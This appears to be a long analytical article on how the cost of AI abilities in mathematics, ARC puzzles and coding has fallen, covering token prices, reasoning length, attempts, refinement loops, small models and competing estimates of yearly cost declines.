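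Better models came out before anyone did such a study. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra had solved five of these in Epoch AI's attempts, so others had solved 12 more in two months. Many came from a single OpenAI release in October. No model that Epoch AI had tested by then had training data from after June, so the published solutions couldn't yet have helped any of them.

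### OpenAI's own mass runs

OpenAI has reported much larger mathematical results than Epoch AI could afford to look for, but it has given only scattered information about their cost.

In August 2026, OpenAI published new results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which an internal version of Astra had found. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, or $200 per problem. At Astra's later price, they would cost about $400 per problem, close to the $326 average for a successful attempt on FrontierMath Erdős. Both figures count only the tokens that led to solutions. If OpenAI tried a hundred problems to get these ten, the real cost per solution was several times higher. Writing the manuscripts and Lean proofs afterwards probably added to the cost too.

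The Navier–Stokes run in September was much larger. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents working at once, using an internal model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. After 88 hours they had a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

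The agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens on this problem, 23 times as many as o3 used on 100 ARC-AGI puzzles in its 1,024-attempt run. The internal model has no list price, but the output would cost $6.5 million at Astra's standard rate of $50 per million tokens, or $3.25 million at the $25 rate for customers who can wait. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars" on a call with reporters. Both estimates are consistent with that, but the executives didn't say whether they meant list prices or the company's own costs, and the estimates leave out the cost of the tokens the agents read.

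OpenAI had started the agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. The whole effort used about 300 billion output tokens, or $15 million at Astra's standard rate, and more than half of that went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. One of those was a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents settled it in about 50 hours, which led OpenAI to move agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler result to build on.

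OpenAI didn't give a token count for the Euler result, but the Navier–Stokes figures allow a rough estimate. If 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, each wrote about 41 a second. At that pace, 100 agents would write about 740 million tokens in 50 hours, which would cost $37,000. Navier–Stokes would then have cost almost 200 times as much as the Euler question, even though its agents started from the Euler solution.

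On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model, and it later withdrew three. The blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) describes the release as 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems. The model mostly worked from a single prompt and used an average of three hours of computation per solution found. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) equates this to three hours of reasoning by the models OpenAI sells. OpenAI did not give a cost in dollars.

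The successful attempts on FrontierMath Erdős cost $4,566 for 287 hours of work, which gives a rough rate of $16 an hour. At that rate, three hours cost about $50, about the same as Astra's cheapest solution of problem 74. If all 4,000 problems in OpenAI's run took three hours each, the run cost about $190,000, or about $500 for each of the 372 groups of results. This estimate is probably too low, because a model usually works longer on problems it can't solve. OpenAI hasn't published a list of the other 3,600 or so problems or the time it spent on them, so the cost of its failures is unknown. Failures made up 98% of Epoch AI's bill.

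## How the same answer becomes cheaper to produce

Open problems stay expensive because most attempts at them fail. Once a model can solve a problem fairly often, later solutions tend to cost less. The cost of a solution is attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token, and developers can lower each factor separately. Halving all three cuts the cost to one eighth.

### Price per token

A language model runs its whole network once for each token it writes, which is called a forward pass. A provider's cost per token is roughly the chip time a pass takes multiplied by the price of that time. Newer chips do more calculations per dollar. Providers can also store the network's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the data a chip must fetch from memory for each pass, though rounding them too coarsely makes the answers worse.

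Long reasoning is expensive partly because the model compares each new token with every earlier one. An attempt of 50,000 tokens, a little shorter than o3's average on ARC-AGI-1, involves about 1.25 billion pairs of tokens. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. If those are the latest 4,000 tokens, the number of pairs falls to about 190 million, but the model can no longer directly access a result from 10,000 tokens earlier.

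Providers also save the network's results for earlier tokens, in what is called the key-value cache, so the model doesn't have to process those tokens again at every step. The cache grows with the text and fills the chip's memory, which limits how many customers one chip can serve at a time. Epoch AI lists compressing the cache, or moving part of it to other memory, among the steady improvements that lower the cost per token. Heavy compression can lose detail, and fetching data from slower memory takes time.

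In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which preserves the quality of the answer. Suppose the draft model proposes four tokens, and each has an 80% chance of passing the check if the ones before it passed. The large model adds one token of its own, so a pass yields about 3.4 tokens on average instead of one. The saving is smaller when the text is less predictable. If the chance is only 30%, a pass yields about 1.4 tokens, and the provider still pays for the draft.

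OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, making token generation more than 15% more efficient. Sol also helped rewrite the kernels, the core code that does the calculations on the chips, and this work cut the total cost of serving the model by 20%.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the reasoning that a strong model writes, so each pass through the network takes fewer calculations. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so benchmark prices may overstate the saving on ordinary work. One small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, does well on ARC's grid puzzles but badly on its games, though distillation may not be the reason.

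There is probably also a size below which distillation cannot produce a capable general model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found a hint of this in mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of the network into sections and run only a few of them for each token. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, these models gave the best value at high accuracy, while undivided models were cheaper at the lowest accuracy. The paper suggests that a section stops being useful once it is too small. The comparison is loose because the mixture models were often newer and may have had other advantages.

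### The o3 price cut

On 10 June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI attributed the cut to better software for running the model and described o3 as the "same exact model—just cheaper" (edwinarbus, 2025, *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro*).

ARC Prize checked the second part of that statement by running o3 on its puzzles again after the price cut and comparing the results with those from before. It "observed no difference in performance," according to Digit Patrox's *ChatGPT o3 API 80% price drop has no impact on performance*. OpenAI is therefore very unlikely to have replaced o3 with a much weaker model, but a loss of two or three points would be hard to detect because each task on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set is worth about one point.

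The retest can't show whether OpenAI made o3 cheaper to run, though Digit Patrox also concludes from it that OpenAI did. The model would have scored the same if OpenAI had simply accepted a smaller margin. Better software is a plausible explanation for the lower price, since engineers often keep tuning it after a model's release. But a fivefold saving within eight weeks would be very large next to the 15% and 20% gains OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 a year later.

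Competition gave OpenAI another reason to cut the price. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today* points out that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had been much cheaper at similar performance. Gemini's output price started at $10 per million tokens, a quarter of o3's old price of $40 and slightly more than o3's new one. A customer who replied to OpenAI's announcement had been paying $20 per million output tokens for o3 by submitting work in batches. The $40 price therefore probably included a good margin or a premium for fast answers. Better software and a thinner margin probably both contributed to the cut, but only OpenAI knows how much each did.

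OpenAI made another 80% price cut in July 2026, this time to the small model GPT-5.6 Luna. The published 15% and 20% gains would together lower Luna's cost by about 30% if both applied in full. OpenAI also credits better routing of requests with a dramatic saving but gives no number. Routing would have to cut the remaining cost by about 70% to account for the whole price change.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the new prices to efficiency at every layer. But the price of the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra fell only 20%, and the price of Sol, the largest, didn't change. Improvements to software that serves all three models can't easily explain such different cuts. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had put pressure on OpenAI. Small models like Luna probably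 face the most direct competition from them.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effects of margins and technical progress on prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to its cost. If closed-model prices fell faster than open-weight prices, the team attributed the difference to shrinking margins. It divided the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in chip prices and counted the remainder as progress in algorithms, including distillation and better training data. Algorithms accounted for more of the total price decline than chips or margins did. The method assumes that open and closed models made technical progress at the same pace, which is hard to check from outside the companies.

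### Fewer tokens per attempt

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill. VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces 80% price drop for o3, its most powerful reasoning model* (2025) reports what the testing company Artificial Analysis paid to run its set of benchmarks on three models:

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the benchmark set | Implied output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $10 | $971 | 97 million |
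| o3, after the cut | $8 | $390 | 49 million |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | $15 | $342 | 23 million |

The last column divides the cost by the output price, which is only a rough guide because it leaves out input tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest total cost despite having the highest price per token. The three models scored differently, so the table compares their costs, not their efficiency.

Developers can train a model to reason more briefly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 for success and efficiency, so that the model takes a more direct path through a task. *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) describes completing longer tasks with fewer tokens as the aim of every generation since GPT-5. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 reached about 27% with roughly a ninth of the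 tokens that o4-mini needed. Such training can go too far if it discourages a model from checking its work, and some FrontierMath problems still need long reasoning.

Models can also do more reasoning in each forward pass. A model that can do two steps of a calculation in one pass doesn't have to write out the intermediate result. Epoch AI reports that the amount of reasoning a model can do in a single pass appears to be growing exponentially, but adds that this may depend on larger models. A larger model costs more per pass, so its higher price per token offsets part of the saving from using fewer tokens.

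When a model works in many steps, much of the cost can come from rereading earlier text. Suppose an AI agent completes a task in 30 requests, and an early request adds a 20,000-token log file to its history. The model reads that file about 30 times, or 600,000 tokens, which costs $1.20 at o3's reduced input price. OpenAI's harness limits the output of any tool to 10,000 tokens unless the model requests more. That limit would halve the cost in this example. The harness also loads descriptions of some tools only when the model needs them.

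Prompt caching makes the remaining rereading cheaper by reusing earlier computation. OpenAI charged $0.50 per million cached input tokens for o3 instead of $2, so nearly all of the rereading in this example would cost a quarter as much. Caching works only if the beginning of the text stays identical, so the harness adds new material only at the end. Keeping a model's private reasoning between steps saves even more, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Shortening a long history can still lose a detail that the model needs later.

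### Fewer attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a huge number of training problems, and training adjusts its network to make successful attempts more likely. Anything that raises p, the chance that one attempt solves a task, reduces the number of attempts a customer has to buy.

To have at least a 90% chance of at least one success, a customer needs N attempts, where N is the smallest number for which (1 − p)^N is 10% or less. The table shows N for four values of p and the total cost at $0.50 per attempt.

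| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts for a 90% chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | $115 |
| 10% | 22 | $11 |
| 50% | 4 | $2 |
| 90% | 1 | $0.50 |

Raising p from 1% to 50% cuts the attempts needed from 230 to 4. Going from 1% to 10% saves 208 attempts, and going from 10% to 50% saves only 18 more. Even if the better model's attempts were ten times as long, four of them would cost $20, less than a fifth of the $115 for the original 230.

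A higher p also makes it easier to choose the right answer. When half of the attempts are right, the right answer will usually be the most common one, so a majority vote can find it without a checker. o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. Newer models can solve most of those puzzles in an ordinary run, because they learned in training much of what o3 had to search for each time.

The developer pays for that learning once. If a hypothetical training run cost $1 million and saved customers $113 on each problem, the savings would equal its cost after about 8,850 problems. For a problem posed only once, making 230 attempts is far cheaper than training.

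Ord is sceptical that reinforcement learning makes answers much cheaper. In Epoch AI's summary of the argument, this training mostly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, so customers have to buy longer outputs to get the benefit. Ord also used a chart that OpenAI published with o1 to estimate how much training it takes to replace test-time compute. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because training improved the score at about half the rate, it would need about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more test-time compute.

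Epoch AI agrees that spending on extra test-time compute is often the better choice for tasks that a model can already solve with enough of it. But it considers the 10,000-fold figure weak, because the figure relies on a few points read off a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis, and because training methods have probably improved a lot since o1.

Gundlach and colleagues provide some independent evidence. About half of the progress they measured on GPQA-Diamond was associated with higher spending per question. On AIME and a bug-fixing benchmark, rising costs explained much less of the progress. They suggest that reinforcement learning may be the reason, since it can improve a model without directly raising the cost of running it. They did not test that explanation, but it makes sense, because competition answers and bug fixes are much easier to check automatically than most other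 work.

Reinforcement learning depends on checking answers, since a developer can't reward success without recognising it. According to Chollet and colleagues, reasoning models can reliably automate a kind of task if their training data covers the subject well and there is a way to check their answers. Assembling that data and building the checks is expensive, specialised work. Without both, p may stay close to zero however much a customer spends.

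### Refinement loops

A customer can't train the model to raise the chance that an attempt succeeds, but can use a refinement loop, which returns the errors in each candidate solution to the model so that the next attempt builds on the last. The model might then start from a program that already gets two of an ARC puzzle's three example pairs right, instead of starting from nothing.

Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, built a loop of this kind around Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 2024. The model wrote Python programs, then wrote new variants of the best ones. According to ARC Prize, the loop produced up to 500 programs per task and scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1, while the model alone scored 14%. Greenblatt's system had scored 43% with about four times as many programs, though it used a weaker model. Berman also kept a variety of candidate programs, because a loop that only improves its current best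 program can get stuck on one that will never work.

In 2025 Berman had the model write its rules in plain English instead of Python. The new system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task and set a record of 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. English can express some rules that are awkward to program, but a computer can't execute them directly, so a model has to apply each rule to the examples, which adds to the cost. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman calls the system 25 times more efficient than o3, whose 6-attempt run ARC Prize then priced at $200 per task. The current estimate for that run is about $27 per task, which makes Berman's system only about three times cheaper.

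Poetiq's loop around Gemini 3 Pro shows that checking can be a better use of money than longer reasoning. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), the loop scored 54% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $30.57 each, while Google's own long-reasoning mode, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 45% at $77.16. However, each additional task the loop solved compared with a single run of Gemini 3 Pro cost about $130.

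Returns shrink when the model is already strong. Imbue (2026), an AI company, used a similar loop to raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks from 88.1% to 95.1%, at $8.71 per task. Each additional solved task therefore cost up to $124. Imbue had gained more with the weaker Gemini 3 Flash, and it expected this difference because scores above 90% leave little room for improvement.

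A loop of testing and repairing answers fails if there is nothing to test against. Each ARC puzzle comes with a few solved examples, but a legal opinion or a business plan doesn't. The model also has to know enough about the subject to propose an answer worth repairing.

Most loops are also built for one kind of task. When Poetiq reported 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with GPT-5.2, an observer objected that the approach was specific to ARC and might not transfer to real work, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. The loop does work with different models, and Poetiq got similar accuracy from Claude Opus 4.5 at about twice the cost. Chollet and colleagues expect AI companies to build general versions of such loops into their products, whose ordinary price would then include the refinement.

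### Very small models

A tiny network might be enough to solve only one kind of puzzle. For example, the Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while large language models have many billions. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, better than much larger models of the time such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

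The model fills in the whole grid at once instead of writing token by token. It keeps a current answer and a separate set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats the cycle. With the settings that did best on Sudoku, one prediction takes 336 passes through a two-layer network (16 rounds of improvement, each with three cycles of seven passes).

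When ARC Prize tested the model, it scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1 at $1.76 per task and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.10. Two months later, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for about a tenth of the price. Much of the small model's cost probably comes from the training it needs on every new puzzle before it can answer. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that such models train on a puzzle's examples beforehand and store what they learn under an identifier for that puzzle, because they don't see the examples when they answer.

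Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that the model solved 40% of the public evaluation tasks when given the correct identifier and none when that identifier was blank or random. To reach 40%, the model also had to answer 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with colours swapped or grids rotated, and take the most common answer. Answering only the original puzzle once gave 29.25%, so the extra copies added 10.75 points, or about one point per doubling, a little less than o3 gained from its extra attempts.

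Training in advance lowers the cost of each new puzzle. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes training a model for 48 hours on 1,280 public puzzles with four high-end chips, then adapting it during the ARC Prize contest. The adaptation took 12,500 steps, less than 2% of all training steps, and fit within the contest's computing limit, which the original method far exceeded. The model scored 6.67% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. At $3 per chip-hour, the advance training would cost $576, or $4.80 for each of the 120 test tasks.

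The contest winner, NVARC, did even more of the work in advance. According to NVIDIA, whose researchers made up the team, long reasoning by large models would not fit within the contest's time limit. The team instead used larger models beforehand to write new puzzles, then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to recognise and adapt the patterns. NVARC published 103,000 of the synthetic puzzles and several million altered copies of puzzles. Its 24% score depended on this preparation, the cost of which is not included in the $0.20 per task.

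Cost comparisons with commercial models can change when a vendor changes its prices. The small system in *BDH-CQ* was 57 times cheaper than GPT-5.6 Luna at Luna's launch price, but only about 11 times cheaper after OpenAI cut the price in July, although neither system had changed.

These networks work only on the format they were trained for. The Tiny Recursive Model places every ARC puzzle on a 30-by-30 grid with ten colours, so it can't process a FrontierMath problem or play an ARC-AGI-3 game without being redesigned and retrained. NVARC's language model is more flexible, but the team would still need new practice puzzles for each new kind of task. That expense makes much more sense for a company with millions of similar tasks than for someone with a few hundred.

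## How fast the cost of a fixed ability falls

The fixed-ability cost is the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a given score. It falls when tokens get cheaper, reasoning gets shorter or fewer attempts are needed. On ARC-AGI-1, the cost of matching o3's 6-attempt score fell 158-fold in a year. Estimates of the yearly fall on other benchmarks vary from about threefold to 900-fold, partly because the studies measured different things over different periods.

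### Token prices at equal scores

In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated how fast the price per token had fallen over the previous three years. It used six benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test. For each benchmark it took the scores of several well-known models as thresholds, listed the later models that reached each threshold at a record low price, and fitted an exponential curve to those prices. The price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the threshold.

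GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA-Diamond in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored 53% at $0.12. The price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI reports 40-fold a year because its fitted curve starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

The highest rates come from the shortest records. The 900-fold figure matches the series for GPT-4o's GPQA-Diamond score, which covers only seven months and four models. The price fell 62-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the curve extends that pace to a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last. In 2026 it called this estimate less than ideal evidence because it leaves out reasoning models, and put the usual fall in cost at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

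### Counting the tokens as well as their price

Suppose an older model answers a question in 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, and a newer reasoning model reaches the same score with 10,000 tokens at $0.50 per million. The price per token has fallen 20-fold, but the cost per question has only halved, from 1 cent to half a cent. A study that tracks only token prices would leave out the increase in tokens per answer.

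Gundlach and colleagues included them by multiplying the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged. They then fitted this equation:

ln(cost) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s)) + c × t

Here s is the model's score as a fraction, t is the date in years, and the fit determines a, b and c. The term with s removes the effect of better scores, so c gives the trend in cost at a fixed score. On GPQA-Diamond c was about −1.67, so the cost fell by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The yearly fall was 11.7-fold on AIME, the mathematics competition, and 4.7-fold on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The last result comes from only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a slight rise in cost to a 32-fold fall.

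The team gives two other reasons why its estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. Its data start in April 2024, after the steep price falls of 2023, and include many more models for each benchmark.

Counting the tokens a model uses doesn't always lower the estimate of how fast cost falls. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score for about a third of the cost, even though each token cost more than three times as much, because it used far fewer tokens. Counting tokens lowered the estimates for 2024 and 2025 because reasoning models were making answers much longer.

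The measured rate of decline also depends on the mix of input and output tokens. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. Many comparisons use a blended price that assumes three input tokens for every output token. Reasoning models often use more output than input, so a blended price makes their costs appear to fall faster than they do.

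### How much comes from algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues studied only open-weight models and adjusted for falling hardware prices, to separate the effect of better methods on cost from the effects of lower profit margins and cheaper chips.

| Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
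| Cheaper hardware | 1.43-fold | 1.43-fold |
| Remainder, credited to algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The ratio of the first two rows estimates the effect of competition and margins. It is 1.15 on GPQA-Diamond and 2.5 on AIME. The two benchmarks therefore give similar estimates for algorithms, even though their total rates differ by more than a factor of two.

The hardware figure assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing power falls 30% a year, but the title of the cited source describes a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the remainder to about 3.5 or 3.6. That change is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the 90% interval for the algorithmic rate on GPQA-Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

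The threefold rate also applies only to models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the fall in hardware prices. The team points out that developers often build models for speed or other abilities, and a buyer who cares only about cost can ignore those models. The threefold rate is right for that buyer, but it doesn't describe the typical new model.

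The earlier analysis removed the effect of hardware differently, by pricing old and new models at what providers charged in mid-2025, when all of them ran on current chips. At equal scores, token prices for open-weight models fell threefold to fourfold a year in a regression over many models, and almost 12-fold when the team compared only the cheapest models. The team concluded that competition and other non-technical causes probably explained much of the 100-fold to 1,000-fold falls that others had reported.

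### Coding tasks: half the cost every two months

A 2025 analysis of WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning coding tasks, counted the full cost of each task and still found a much faster fall. It tracked the cheapest model that could reach each accuracy level, in 5-point steps, month by month over about two years. The cost halved roughly every two months, a fall of about 64-fold a year.

The estimated rate at which cost falls depends heavily on how the curve is fitted. Three reasonable methods gave halving times from 1.7 to 2.4 months, or yearly falls from 146-fold to 33-fold. The same methods applied to Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with a shorter record, gave yearly falls from 31-fold to more than 3,000-fold.

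A single comparison can give two annual rates, depending on the end date. GPT-4's June 2023 version cost about $0.60 per WeirdML task, and Llama 3.3 70B matched its score for about $0.0014, a 430-fold fall. Llama 3.3 came out 18 months after that GPT-4 version, which gives a rate of 57-fold a year. The rate is about 16-fold a year if measured over the 26 months to August 2025, when the analysis still listed Llama 3.3 as the cheap replacement.

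This method measures the fall in cost from the date a model first reaches an accuracy level, and that model is usually new and expensive. The analysis also ran most models in mid-2025 and used those prices for earlier dates, which could make some open-weight models look cheaper at release than they were.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | price per token | about 2022 to early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
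| WeirdML analysis | cost per task | mid-2023 to August 2025 | about 64-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of a benchmark run | April 2024 to late 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Same study, algorithms only | open-weight cost, less hardware gains | April 2024 to late 2025 | about 3-fold |
| ARC-AGI-1, at o3's 6-attempt score | cost per task | December 2024 to December 2025 | 158-fold |

For a benchmark with no cost record of its own, a 5-fold to 10-fold fall is the best default, because that estimate takes token counts into account, covers several kinds of task and includes the first year of reasoning models. The faster rates apply to particular tests soon after a new score became possible.

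These rates don't apply to a customer who always buys the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year on the three benchmarks. For example, if computation becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the top score costs 10 times as much.

### Training efficiency is a different quantity

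A developer can also become more efficient at training, which means reaching the same ability with less computation before release. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the training computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one ability scale. They then related a model's ability C to its training computation F:

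C = k × ln(F) + b

The number k measures how much ability increases with extra computation, and b rises as methods improve. To estimate k, the team compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, each year. If a model took 10^25 operations to train, an equally capable model would need about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later.

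The estimate is sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold fall, while Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold fall, which the team distrusts. The team's full range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

The sixfold figure for training and the threefold figure for test-time algorithms measure different trends, and a developer can improve one while making the other worse. Distillation uses extra computation before release to make a model cheaper to run, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out. Reasoning models often do the reverse. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, but o1 scored 142.5 on a broad capabilities index and GPT-4o scored 127. Part of that gain came from longer answers, which customers pay for each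 time, but a method that compares ability only with training computation counts the whole gain as training efficiency.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He also shows that scores rose across three successive Claude Sonnet models while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on the same day that much of the recent gain in AI capabilities came from better algorithms and not only from more computation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, which also summarises Kaplan's article. Kaplan's figures support the view that training methods are improving quickly, but they don't give a yearly rate. They also don't show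 what the models cost to use, since a model trained with little computation can still write very long answers.

Training progress may not be steady either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This isn't a sevenfold gain in efficiency, because larger training runs can lower the loss as well as better methods can. But it makes Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate, which uses data up to 2025, a weaker guide to 2026.

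### The dispute over o3's price

After OpenAI announced o3, an online discussion began with the complaint that running it probably cost more than hiring an expert mathematician for each problem. One commenter called o3's price a poor guide to future prices and expected the same ability to become "orders of magnitude cheaper" within months. The commenter reasoned that companies usually make a model efficient enough to sell before they announce it, but that OpenAI had shown o3 early, perhaps to answer claims that AI progress was slowing, and had probably not yet looked for easy savings.

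A sceptic replied that a task being possible for $1 million is weak evidence that it will soon be cheap, since neither GPT-4 nor AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go, became 1,000 times cheaper in five months. The optimist pointed out that the neural network in the chess program Stockfish runs on a laptop. The sceptic answered that Stockfish's network has a different design and only evaluates positions, while AlphaZero's also proposes moves.

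The cost of matching the o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1 fell as far as the optimist expected, but it took longer, and the sceptic was right about the first few months. Four months after the preview was announced, the released o3 scored 53% at medium effort, well below the 75.7% of the preview's cheaper, 6-attempt run. Later in 2025, Berman's loop beat 75.7% at about a third of that run's cost. A year after the announcement, Gemini 3 Flash beat the 6-attempt run at 1/158 of its cost, and GPT-5.2 Pro beat the 1,024-attempt run at about 1/390 of its cost. Early in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the 1,024-attempt run at about 1/8,800 of its cost, or 1/880 using the lowest of the four possible prices for o3.

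The sceptic's comparison with GPT-4 can be checked against Epoch AI's token prices. Eight months after GPT-4's release, the cheapest model to match its score on GPQA-Diamond was GPT-4 Turbo, which cost 2.5 times less. After 14 months, the price of matching GPT-4 had fallen 288-fold on GPQA-Diamond and 17-fold on MMLU. The price did not fall 1,000-fold on either test in the 21 to 23 months that the records cover.

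The two commenters also meant different things by the cost of an ability. The sceptic meant making the same model faster, and the only known saving of that kind for o3 is the fivefold price cut of June 2025. The optimist meant the ability itself, which became cheap mainly because later models needed far fewer tokens and attempts. The optimist had said it would count against test-time compute if a model of a given size always needed about the same number of tries. There is no evidence that o3 itself ever needed fewer tries, but its successors did.

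Nobody can score the forecasts on FrontierMath because OpenAI never published what o3's run cost. The nearest evidence is that the cost of reaching a score close to o3's fell by a factor of three in the eight months between o4-mini and GPT-5.2. That fits the sceptic's forecast better.

### Reasons to doubt a long extrapolation

Extrapolating from a few months of data can exaggerate how fast costs fall in a year. Gundlach and colleagues observe that on AIME a model costing $0.10 could match what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier. At that pace, the cost would fall 10,000-fold in a year, but they measured a yearly rate of 11.7-fold over the whole period.

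The cost of an ability also seems to fall more slowly as the ability ages. Models in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores became 31 times cheaper per year, and those in the lowest band only 1.7 times. A score that only the strongest model can reach is expensive because few models compete at that level, and the price drops quickly when smaller models catch up. Later savings have to come from better methods and hardware, because competition can't lower prices further once profit margins are gone. If competition accounts for a factor of 2.5 in the 11.7-fold yearly fall on AIME, the fall would then slow to 4.7-fold per year.

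The assumed rate of decline matters more with each year. Epoch AI gives the example of a software task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it. After two years, the task would cost $500 if the cost fell tenfold a year, or about $5,600 if it fell threefold.

Leaked test questions can also make the cost of an ability seem to fall more than it has, because a small model that saw the answers in training can match the score of a large model that had to work them out. Epoch AI considers its 2025 estimate unusually vulnerable to this problem. But the cost of solving WeirdML's tasks also fell quickly, and those tasks are less likely to appear in training data, so leaks are unlikely to explain the whole trend.

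Cheap models may also do better on tests than in use. In Epoch AI's data, Phi 4 is the last and cheapest model in 9 of 21 series, and it matched GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond. But it isn't among the models that set record-low prices at GPT-4 Turbo's level in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. Phi 4 was cheap enough to set a record there, so it must have been rated below that level or not rated at all.

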